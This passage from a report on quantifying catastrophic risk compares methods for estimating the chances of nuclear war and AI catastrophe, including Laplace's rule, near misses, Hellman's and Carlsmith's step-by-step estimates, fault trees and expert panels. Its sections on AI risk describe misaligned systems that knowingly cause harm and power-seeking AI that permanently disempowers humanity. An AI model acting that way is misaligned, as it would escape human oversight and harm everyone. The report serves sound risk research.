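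| Misinformed | Leaders act on false information or faulty analysis, such as a false warning of attack |

For AI, Shah and colleagues list four areas of risk. The first is misuse, in which a user deliberately gets a system to do harm, for example by attacking a country's infrastructure. The second is misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. This area includes most of what people call loss of control. The third is mistakes, in which the system does not know that its actions will cause harm, as when an AI system running a power grid burns out a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The fourth is structural risk, in which harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it. Human control could erode gradually this way if companies and governments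 each hand over one decision after another because their rivals are doing so.

An unauthorised launch on the nuclear list resembles misalignment on the AI list, because in both cases a subordinate acts against the wishes of those in charge. But the nuclear routes all end with the use of a nuclear weapon, while the AI routes have no common endpoint. Shah and colleagues grouped the AI routes by the kind of remedy they need, which is more useful to engineers than to forecasters. Someone estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe has to describe the event as well as the route to it.

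### Sudden and gradual AI catastrophes

In the most familiar AI scenarios, a superintelligent system with a harmful goal quickly takes over in a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. Ord even treats decisiveness as part of what makes something an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh contrasts the decisive hypothesis with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

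The decisive route starts with one AI system whose influence reaches every part of society and grows unchecked. In the accumulative route, many different systems each disrupt a particular part of society, and the disruptions slowly make each other worse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040 that does not depend on a superintelligent system. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed much of people's trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and distrust hampers efforts to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

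One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and cites the worldwide disruption from COVID-19. This connectedness is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it does not show that the survivors could never rebuild. The 2040 story clearly describes a global catastrophe, but the catastrophe is existential only if it is permanent, and permanence is the least supported part of the story.

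The accumulative hypothesis is also hard to test. It relies on critical thresholds beyond which society can no longer correct itself, but Kasirzadeh leaves their values to later work and suggests monitoring and computer simulations. Until someone sets those values, almost any bad news about AI could count as evidence of accumulation. The hypothesis is still useful for planning research because it calls for different data. Tests of a powerful AI system may reveal something about the decisive route, but they would miss a slow loss of trust in banks or elections.

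### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Disaster researchers start with the society that the event would hit. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, write the relationship as a formula:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

"Governing Boring Apocalypses" states that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die", while exposure is where the two meet. In a nuclear winter, the hazard would be the soot, the vulnerability might be dependence on a few staple crops with no alternative source of food, and the exposure would be the share of the world's farmland that lost its sunlight.

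Some analysts would want a separate term for response, meaning what people do once the disaster has begun. Liu and colleagues instead count failures of response as vulnerabilities, including weak crisis organisations and public distrust of the authorities. A separate term may be useful because a government can improve its emergency plans without changing what farmers grow.

Societies accept some vulnerabilities on purpose. Liu and colleagues give the example of the US policy of being ready to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. The policy makes deterrence more credible. It also raises the chance of an accidental war, because the warning systems can fail, and a researcher who counted only warheads would miss that risk.

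Studying one hazard at a time also hides how hazards affect each other. AI surveillance could help catch someone engineering a pandemic. It could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents, and it could reveal nuclear forces that had been safe because they were hidden, which might make a first strike more tempting. A specialist in superintelligence would have no reason to look for this nuclear danger. Liu and colleagues add that people may feel safe after dealing with a spectacular hazard even though society remains as fragile as before.

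The formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation. Its three terms have no units and are hard to tell apart. Liu and colleagues themselves list misaligned AI as an intentional vulnerability and AI in general as a form of exposure, though most people would call AI a hazard. Two analysts could sort the same facts differently, but using the formula would make both consider food supplies and institutions as well as weapons.

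### Routes that overlap or go missing

A list of routes may be incomplete or contain overlaps, as the National Academies and Shah and colleagues admit about their own lists. For example, if a computer fault produces a false alarm and a president responds by launching missiles, the war is both accidental and misinformed. Routes that start with AI can also end in nuclear war. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that even existing AI can make other catastrophes more likely, for instance if an AI arms race leads to conflict between major powers.

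Adding estimates of AI risk and nuclear risk gives the wrong total if both or neither include a nuclear war caused by AI. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10% and that of a nuclear catastrophe is 5%, and both figures include a 2% chance of such a war. Adding them gives 15%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 13% if the figures do not otherwise overlap. If the AI researcher and the nuclear researcher each exclude the war because they expect the other to count it, their figures are 8% and 3%, and the total is 11%.

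Routes can also affect each other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an obedient system is also useful to people with bad goals. They think safer techniques are possible in principle. A study that credits a technique with reducing misalignment should therefore also re-estimate the risk of misuse.

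Leaving out routes makes the total probability too low. The National Academies tell analysts to include every class of route they can envision, and concede that the next nuclear war may start for a reason everyone has overlooked. The Academies also quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in a foreword to a book on Pearl Harbor that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Inventing more detailed stories does not solve this, because each added detail makes a story less likely. Kasirzadeh's exact sequence of events in 2040 is very improbable, even if some gradual collapse is not. Broad classes are safer, provided the analyst keeps some probability for routes nobody has listed.

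### A question someone could answer

Some studies do not need an overall probability. Baum argues that an action that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking however large or small the risk is. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, declines to estimate the risk of nuclear war and asks whether studying it could produce useful advice even without a precise answer. The National Academies see more value in narrow questions, such as how likely a detector at a border crossing is to register a given level of radiation.

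For someone who needs a probability, a usable nuclear question might be "What is the chance that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan starts before 2037 and kills more than 10 million people, including through famine, within ten years of the first explosion?" An AI question might be "What is the chance that, before 2037, an AI system acting against its developer's intentions kills more than 10 million people within a year?" The AI question leaves out misuse, mistakes and slow collapse, which need their own questions. It also leaves out a permanent loss of human control in which nobody dies. To ask about that, a researcher would have to decide what an observer would see, such as no government being able to shut the systems down any more.

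## Estimating probability from past events and chains of events

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Those 81 years are the obvious starting point for estimating the chance of a nuclear war next year. Turning them into a probability takes only one line of arithmetic, but it is harder to judge how reliable the estimate is.

### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

The usual tool is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives the chance that it happens in the next one:

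chance next time = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

With each year as a trial and no events so far, this is 1/83, or about 1.2% a year.

The added 1 and 2 come from assuming that the analyst initially considered every annual probability between 0 and 100% equally plausible. Before any evidence, with s and n both zero, the rule gives 1/2. The 1.2% figure therefore depends on having started with even odds of a nuclear war in the first year, which is an odd belief. Another standard starting assumption gives more weight to very low and very high probabilities. It changes the formula to (s + ½) / (n + 1), which halves the estimate to 0.6% with the same data.

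A different calculation, which needs no starting beliefs, finds how high the annual chance of nuclear war could be before 81 years without one became surprising. If the chance is p every year, the probability of 81 years without a war is (1 − p)⁸¹. This falls to 5% when p is about 3.6%, which statisticians call a 95% upper bound. The common shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of years gives 3.7%. There is no lower bound above zero, because 81 years without a war would also be expected if the annual chance were tiny.

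| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The record is good evidence against an annual chance of 10%. It also favours 0.1% over 3% by about 11 to 1, but that isn't enough to settle the matter. Someone who started out thinking 3% ten times as likely as 0.1% would now be roughly undecided. The record favours 0.1% over 1% by only 2 to 1, and it barely distinguishes between figures below 0.1%. These differences matter because an annual chance of 3% makes a nuclear war within a century about 95% likely, while 0.1% makes it less than 10% likely. Waiting for better data isn't practical, since it would take about 3,000 years without a nuclear war to bring the upper bound down to 0.1%.

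The risk has varied from year to year, but all of these estimates treat it as constant. Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford who has long worked on nuclear risk, thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than 10% of all the risk since 1955. His 2021 chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, still uses a constant annual rate for the future because, he says, nobody knows when the next such month will come.

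The method fails for AI because there is no natural choice of trial. Counting years since the field got its name in 1956 gives an annual probability of 1/72, or 1.4%, while counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gives 1/6, or 17%. Neither figure means much, since each year's systems can do things that earlier ones could not. Beard, Rowe and Fox report in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy extrapolated from past AI failures but did not arrive at a probability.

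### Near misses

Counting only the wars that happened leaves out a lot of information. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss where heads means nuclear war. The coin has always landed tails, but in 1962 it teetered on its edge first. Someone who saw that would trust the coin less than someone who saw only the results.

His example of how to use such evidence is the Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Before July 2000 no Concorde had had a fatal crash, so an analyst who counted only crashes would have called it the safest plane in the world. Then a tyre burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. The airlines already had data on the start of that chain. Concorde tyres had failed at 10 to 100 times the rate on slower airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Investigators could have estimated the probability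 of the remaining steps from fires on other aircraft.

Near misses also help in estimating the probability of natural hazards. In an example from Beard, Rowe and Fox, asteroids of a certain size hit Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. A century of data will probably contain no impact, so counting only impacts would underestimate the danger. Counting asteroids that passed close by would help correct the estimate.

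Nuclear near misses are harder to use, partly because people disagree about which events count. Hellman's examples of lesser crises since 2000 include the wars in Georgia and Ukraine, but also the attacks of 11 September 2001, the invasion of Iraq and NATO's intervention in Libya. Someone who saw no plausible path from the last three to nuclear war would have a list half as long.

A longer list of near misses doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk, though. Suppose historians find 20 near misses in 81 years, none of which led to war. That is about one every four years, and Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1-in-22 chance of ending in war. Multiplying the yearly rate by that chance gives a risk of 1.1% a year. If the historians find 100 near misses, such events are five times as common, but each looks about a fifth as dangerous, and the risk is 1.2% a year. Counting near misses therefore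 gives about the same figure as the bare record. The count improves the estimate only if the analyst also knows how close each near miss came to war.

Kennedy and his advisers disagreed about how likely the Cuban missile crisis was to lead to war. Kennedy put the chance between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at one in 100, and Douglas Dillon saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. None of them knew that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion. This is a good reason to think that Bundy was too optimistic, but it doesn't show what the probability was. Hellman suggests a chance of about 25% that Arkhipov's submarine would have fired, since one of the two officers involved wanted to use the torpedo. For a confrontation between NATO and Russian troops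 at Pristina airport in 1999, his first rough estimate is a 50% chance that the British general would have obeyed an order he feared might start a war, because one of the two generals involved favoured the action. But a disagreement between two people is too little evidence to estimate how officers generally behave.

People also disagree about what a near miss is evidence of. When officers recognise a false alarm as false, pessimists emphasise that the warning system failed, while optimists emphasise that the human check worked. Many Concorde tyres had burst, so engineers could measure how often the next barrier held. Researchers can't do the same for crises like the Cuban missile crisis, because there has been only one.

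Hellman currently estimates the risk of a major nuclear war to be on the order of 1% a year. He rejects 10% as too high because 66 years had passed without such a war when he wrote. He argues that 0.1% is too low because it would mean surviving for about a thousand years, and one major crisis in 66 years implies about 15 in that time. This second argument depends heavily on how dangerous each crisis is. If each has a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance that at least one of the 15 does is 79%. With Bundy's figure of 1% per crisis, that chance falls to 14%, and 0.1% a year is no longer obviously too low.

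After Russia invaded Ukraine, Hellman (2022) wrote in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the world had gone from playing Russian roulette once every 15 years to playing it once a year while the war lasted. With a six-chamber revolver, the annual risk of disaster rises from about 1% to 17%. Even at 17%, there is a 48% chance that four years would pass without disaster, so the claim would take a long time to refute.

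### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who use the past to estimate how often extinction-causing catastrophes happen will systematically underestimate their frequency, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could observe.

Philosophers now dispute whether the bias exists. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it does not, and a simple example helps to show why he may be right. Suppose 2,000 inhabited planets have weapons that could kill everyone on them. The chance of a war that does so is 3% a year on half of the planets and 0.1% a year on the other half. After 81 years, about 85 of the dangerous planets and 922 of the safer ones still have people on them, and none of the survivors has seen such a war. Those on the dangerous planets will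 underestimate their danger on average, which is the bias that worries Ćirković and colleagues. But a survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on should still think the safer kind more likely, by 922 to 85, or about 11 to 1, which are the same odds the ordinary calculation gives.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that survivors can learn from a clean record, although a believer in the shadow can reply that they were bound to see one. Its example is a planet where the colour of the sky is connected to past catastrophes. If you simulated the planet's history many times, observers who still had a blue sky after a million years would underestimate the danger on average. But the colour adds nothing to what they already know from their historical record, so they have no reason to adjust their estimate because of it. The essay concludes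 that survivors likewise have no reason to adjust their estimate because they survived.

The dispute matters less for estimating the chance of nuclear war than for estimating the chance of extinction, because the anthropic shadow applies only to wars that leave no observers. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan in 1999 would have left billions of people alive to write about it, so the fact that none happened is ordinary evidence about how likely such a war was.

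### Multiplying the steps

When an event has never happened, an analyst can split the path to it into steps and estimate the probability of each. The probability of the whole path is the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given both, and so on. The steps need not be independent, as long as the analyst estimates each one assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

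Hellman published a calculation of this kind in 2008, considering only one trigger for a full-scale nuclear war, a crisis over Cuba. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman 2012), a handout for his students, sets out the inputs.

| Step | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could set off a major crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | Three such events in 50 years |
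| It turns into a major crisis | 1/3 | One of the three did |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | Participants' views of the 1962 crisis |
| Full-scale war follows | 10% to 50% | Judgement |

The three events were the US deployment of missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and US plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. Together, the first two rows give a 2% chance of a Cuban crisis each year. The low estimate for full-scale war is then 2% × 10% × 10% = 0.02% a year, and the high one is 2% × 50% × 50% = 0.5%.

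Hellman's 2021 chapter gives the lower end of one of these ranges as 1% instead of 10%, which looks like a slip. In an article for physicists, Hellman compared the danger to living beside 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants. He assumed each plant has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year, so the comparison matches an annual risk of 0.02% to 0.5%.

The figures from history are no more solid than the two guesses below them. If major crises occur at random at a constant rate, one crisis in 50 years is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with any rate from about 0.05% to 11% a year. That range spans a factor of more than 200, while each of the guesses spans a factor of five. Hellman allows that 1% or 4% would be as defensible as 2%, but the data are consistent with a much wider range.

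Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every other trigger, from a crisis over Georgia to nuclear terrorism, but this holds only if the inputs are right. He chose Cuba knowing that the world had come closest to war there, and choosing a place for that reason tends to overstate how often crises happen there. He also kept some figures low on purpose to avoid seeming alarmist, which Beard, Rowe and Fox describe as openly cherry-picking evidence. By 2021 he had stopped doing this. He had also merged the first two steps into a single rate of major crises, because fewer inputs leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

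### Six steps to an AI catastrophe

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind for AI in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, while working at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems would seek power against people's wishes and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It considers systems that make plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science or strategy.

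| Step, given all the earlier ones | Carlsmith's figure in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
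| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI could explain only part of the rise. Even if the first step were certain and the others stayed the same, the product would be 7.9%, so he must also have become more worried about something else.

Hellman could at least count some events, but every figure in Carlsmith's list is a personal judgement, and Carlsmith describes these judgements as unstable. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Small changes to the six figures can have a large effect on their product. Few people could honestly claim to know any of these probabilities to within ten percentage points, yet raising every figure by ten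 points (and the last one to 100%) gives 12.7%, while lowering each by ten gives 1.6%.

Carlsmith also discusses how long chains tend to push estimates down, whatever the subject, because people dislike giving very high probabilities. Ten steps at 80% each come to 11%, even if the author regards each step as nearly obvious. People also struggle to imagine fully that the earlier steps have come true. In a world where AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, people would know much more about how hard such systems are to control, and an estimate for the next step should reflect that. As a check, Carlsmith reworked the argument with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a weak test, since he already knew the longer version's answer.

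His total is also too low as an estimate for all AI catastrophes. It leaves out deliberate misuse, and he thought that even catastrophes from power-seeking AI could happen without all six steps. He would have added a percentage point or two for these. Carlsmith did not want readers to rely on the number. He gave it because a phrase like "significant risk" would have made it harder for others to say where they disagreed. The list has worked well for this, since someone who thinks the third step is 10% knows which part of the argument to challenge.

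### Fault trees

A chain describes one route to a failure. Engineers combine several routes in a fault tree, which starts with the failure at the top and works backwards through its possible causes. An "and" gate joins causes that must all occur, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Causes are joined by an "or" gate if any one of them is enough. If two such causes are independent and have probabilities p and q, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

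A fault tree for a nuclear launch in response to a false alarm might use the following invented figures. Each year there is a 10% chance that satellites wrongly report a large attack, and a 10% chance that radar does. The "or" gate combines these into a 19% chance of at least one such report. A launch also requires officers to miss the mistake (2%) and leaders to decide to fire (10%), so the "and" gate gives 19% × 2% × 10% = 0.038% a year, or about 1 in 2,600. Halving the chance that officers miss the mistake would halve the total, but even perfect satellites would leave more than half of the risk because radar could still wrongly report an attack. A fault tree can be useful for comparing such changes even if nobody trusts the total.

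Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum have built fault trees for both nuclear war and AI. The nuclear tree, made with Kelly Hostetler, covers inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The chance of that mistake depends partly on whether the two countries are already in a crisis. In the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) found only limited data on how often crises occur and how long they last. The main case in which US strategic forces went on high alert was, once again, the Cuban missile crisis. They drew partly on Hellman to estimate the chance of a crisis.

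Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the method to an AI system that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Their tree combines features of the system with human decisions about its development and management, and they added a diagram of actions that might block each path. They took the structure from published arguments about superintelligence. The nuclear team could look up records of false alarms, but no such records existed for any of the main AI steps, so the AI tree is best read as showing what people would need to estimate.

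### When the steps depend on each other

The simple gates give wrong answers when causes are connected. Suppose a country will launch only if both its satellites and its radar report an attack, and each has a 1% chance of a false report during a crisis. If the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. But suppose both send their data through one computer centre, where a fault makes both report an attack in 1 crisis out of 200. Each system can still have a false report in 1% of crises overall, but the chance that both do is now about 1 in 200, roughly 50 times higher than the estimate that assumed independence.

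A Bayesian network can represent this connection. It is a diagram in which each circle stands for an uncertain quantity and each arrow for a direct influence. Here, arrows would run from the computer centre to the satellites and the radar. Each circle has a table giving the probability of each possible value for every combination of its inputs. When new evidence arrives, such as a false alarm on one system, software uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of everything connected to it. Any fault tree can be redrawn as a Bayesian network without losing information.

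These networks require many more numbers. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, rows. When there is little data, the results also depend heavily on the probabilities the modeller starts with. Ordinary networks cannot contain loops, which makes them awkward for modelling an arms race, in which each side keeps reacting to the other.

Dependence also affects the range around an estimate. Hellman got his lowest figure by combining all the low values and his highest by combining all the high ones. If errors in the inputs are independent, both extremes are unlikely. The usual remedy is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the answer, and repeats this many times. But someone who is too pessimistic about one step is probably too pessimistic about the next, so a simulation that treats the errors as independent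 gives too narrow a range. Carlsmith noticed this problem when he tried a simulation on his own figures.

### From reactors to AI systems

Engineers call the combination of these tools probabilistic risk assessment. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees together with event trees, which trace forwards from an initial mishap to its possible outcomes. Several groups have recently tried to adapt the approach to AI.

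The main difficulty with AI is that a model has no parts with known failure rates. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the figures. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain that a neural network cannot be divided this way, and that its behaviour can change with each round of training. It may also fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare the task to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

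Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors for broad bands, such as a factor of ten, instead of exact probabilities. Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths from the system to possible harms and back from harms to the system, and record their assumptions. Using a systematic list is better than assessing only the dangers that are already widely discussed. The bands also reflect uncertainty better than exact figures do, but they become very wide when combined. If each of three steps is known only to within a factor of ten, the combined estimate could vary by a factor of 1,000.

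Other researchers start from particular scenarios. Murray and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine causal paths to harm with specialists' estimates and Monte Carlo simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to cyberattacks. The team first used intelligence reports and past cases to estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, and put this estimate into a Bayesian network. They then estimated how much AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Cyberattacks are a sensible subject because, unlike AI takeovers, they happen all the time, but the resulting figures do not directly measure the risk of extinction.

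In September 2026 Jackson, Raman and colleagues, in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, reported on a workshop of 22 specialists. They found no agreement on whether fault trees, Bayesian networks or something else suits a given AI risk, and noted that results from different kinds of model are hard to compare. They also noted that increasing a model's inputs from five to ten raises the number of pairs that might be connected from ten to 45. Most current models treat the inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas, mathematical functions that can model such connections by linking uncertain quantities so that they tend to rise and fall together. But someone still has to decide how strong the link is, and for AI there is little data to go on.

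### One model, two answers

Researchers who accept the same simple model can still reach very different estimates. Some virologists alter influenza viruses to learn what would make them spread more easily, and critics worry that an accident could start a pandemic. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk, and so did Ron Fouchier, a virologist who does such research. According to Beard, Rowe and Fox, both sides used the same model, in which a laboratory worker becomes infected and then biosecurity measures fail to contain the virus. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

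If the disagreement was spread evenly over the two steps, the sides differed by a factor of more than 3,000 on each. They disagreed partly about which past accidents are relevant, as Fouchier argued that safety standards have generally improved. Both sides based their calculations on evidence, but a reader who saw only one calculation could not have known how much the result depended on the choice of data. This is one reason Beard, Rowe and Fox rate such simple models low for rigour. When a study comes from only one team, it helps to ask what values its critics would have used in the same formula.

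A total is also too low if it leaves out some of the ways a nuclear war could start. Hellman's calculation and the tree for inadvertent war both concern the United States and Russia. The National Academies describe several other routes. China, for instance, has missiles and command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so in a war over Taiwan, a US strike on conventional missiles might look to Beijing like the start of an attack on its nuclear weapons. In March 2022, a fault during maintenance sent an Indian missile into Pakistan.

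Some failures may not fit into a tree. *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a study edited by Scouras (2021), asks how far the risk of nuclear war can be researched. It grew out of conversations with Hellman that began in 2008, and compares historical case studies, expert judgement, probabilistic risk assessment and the theory of complex systems. A complex system can fail because of the way its parts interact, even when no single part has obviously failed. If nuclear deterrence is such a system, as the study argues, then listing component failures will miss some of the danger. Scouras concludes in the closing chapter, *Reflections*, that no single approach is "a silver bullet" and that researchers should combine what they learn from each. On this view, research can improve on intuition, but someone still has to decide how much weight each approach deserves.

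### The chance that the argument is wrong

An estimate from any of these methods holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A published estimate is only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that a report puts this at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then:

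P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The resulting probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the report's calculation more precise would barely change it.

An error rate of one in a thousand is an optimistic estimate for scientific papers. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Ord and colleagues suggest checking the theory, the model and the calculation separately. For an asteroid, the theory is gravity, the model includes the choice of which planets to include, and the calculation is the arithmetic.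 Although nobody doubted the theory, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another required metric ones.

Correcting a flaw in an argument could just as well lower a moderate estimate of risk as raise it. But nearly any correction will raise an estimate of one in a billion, because there is almost no room below it. By the same reasoning, doubt about an argument should lower an estimate close to 100%.

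The formula also applies to Hellman's work. His first three steps give a 0.2% to 1% chance each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon. If there is a 20% chance that his reasoning is badly wrong, and the analyst would then fall back on the 1.2% from Laplace's rule, the low estimate doubles to 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 1.2% = 0.4%. More than half of that comes from the possibility that Hellman is wrong. The high estimate rises only slightly, from 1% to 1.04%. The low end of such a range therefore deserves the most suspicion.

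A second, independent argument for the same conclusion strengthens the case, because the two are less likely to both be wrong than either one is alone. Many estimates of nuclear risk depend on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so they support each other less than their number suggests.

Analysts of nuclear risk can fall back on 81 years of experience, however thin. Advanced AI has no such record, so if the argument behind an estimate is unsound, the fallback figure has to come from somebody's judgement as well. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's 2021 argument, which puts the risk at 5%, is unsound. If the reader would then put the risk at 1%, the total is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 1% = 3.8%. If the reader would put it at 20%, the total is 9.5%.

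## Asking experts and forecasters

Many of the numbers in fault trees and similar models come from people's judgement. Expert elicitation is a set procedure for obtaining such judgements from specialists and combining them. Ordinary meetings are a poor way to do this because people defer to the most senior person and dislike changing their minds in front of colleagues.

### Running a panel

The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. In one of its first uses, seven specialists estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cripple the US arms industry. In a Delphi study, a coordinator chooses a panel, writes the questions, and privately collects each member's first estimate and written reasons. The coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the estimates and reasons, without names. Members whose answers are far from the rest explain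 why, everyone revises their estimates in private, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing.

Agreement in the last round doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate. In the RAND study, the highest answer was about 100 times the lowest at first, but only roughly twice the lowest by the last round. Good arguments may explain some of that change, but people also move towards the middle once they see a summary of the group's answers. A study should therefore publish the first estimates as well as the last.

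The results of an expert survey depend heavily on who is on the panel. For a survey of nuclear risk, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, emailed 514 specialists and advertised through professional networks. They also asked candidates to name two people who would largely agree with them and two who would largely disagree. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 had enough experience, and 110 finished the first survey. Specialists who think numerical estimates of nuclear risk are meaningless presumably dropped out early, so the panel probably has too many people who are comfortable giving a number.

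People can interpret a loosely worded question differently without anyone noticing. At three workshops in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), participants estimated how likely a crisis was to escalate, with no time limit except the length of the crisis. Nuclear specialists expected the fighting to move fast, and some thought a one-year limit would hardly change their estimates. Most of the professional forecasters expected it to move slowly and would have given lower estimates with that limit. The workshops used a variation on the Delphi method in which participants discussed their reasons face to face but kept their estimates private.

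### Giving better judges more weight

Delphi normally gives every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that weights experts by their accuracy on test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, middle and high figure. The true value should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, above the high figure 5% of the time, and otherwise equally often on either side of the middle figure.

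Over 20 questions, a perfect judge of uncertainty would on average have one true value below the range, nine in its lower half, nine in its upper half and one above it. The calibration score is roughly the probability that such a judge would do at least as badly as the expert by chance. An expert whose results split 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores 0.83, while an overconfident expert whose results split 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores 0.006. A second score rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't earn a high weight by giving ranges too wide to miss. The expert's weight is the two scores multiplied together, or zero if calibration is very poor. If these two experts gave equally narrow ranges, the first would get nearly 140 times the weight of the second.

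Using test questions to judge experts assumes that skill on those questions carries over to the question being studied. That is reasonable for someone estimating how much soot a burning city produces, because an analyst can test them on past fires. But there are no similar questions with known answers for testing someone who estimates the chance that a war or an AI system ends humanity.

### Turning many answers into one

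Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 30%. Their mean is 8.3% and their median, or middle answer, is 1%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds. The analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back:

(0.00100 × 0.00503 × 0.0101 × 0.111 × 0.429)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0189, or a probability of about 1.9%

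The three methods also react differently when one person changes their mind.

| Method | Original answers | If 30% becomes 60% | If 0.1% becomes one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.3% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
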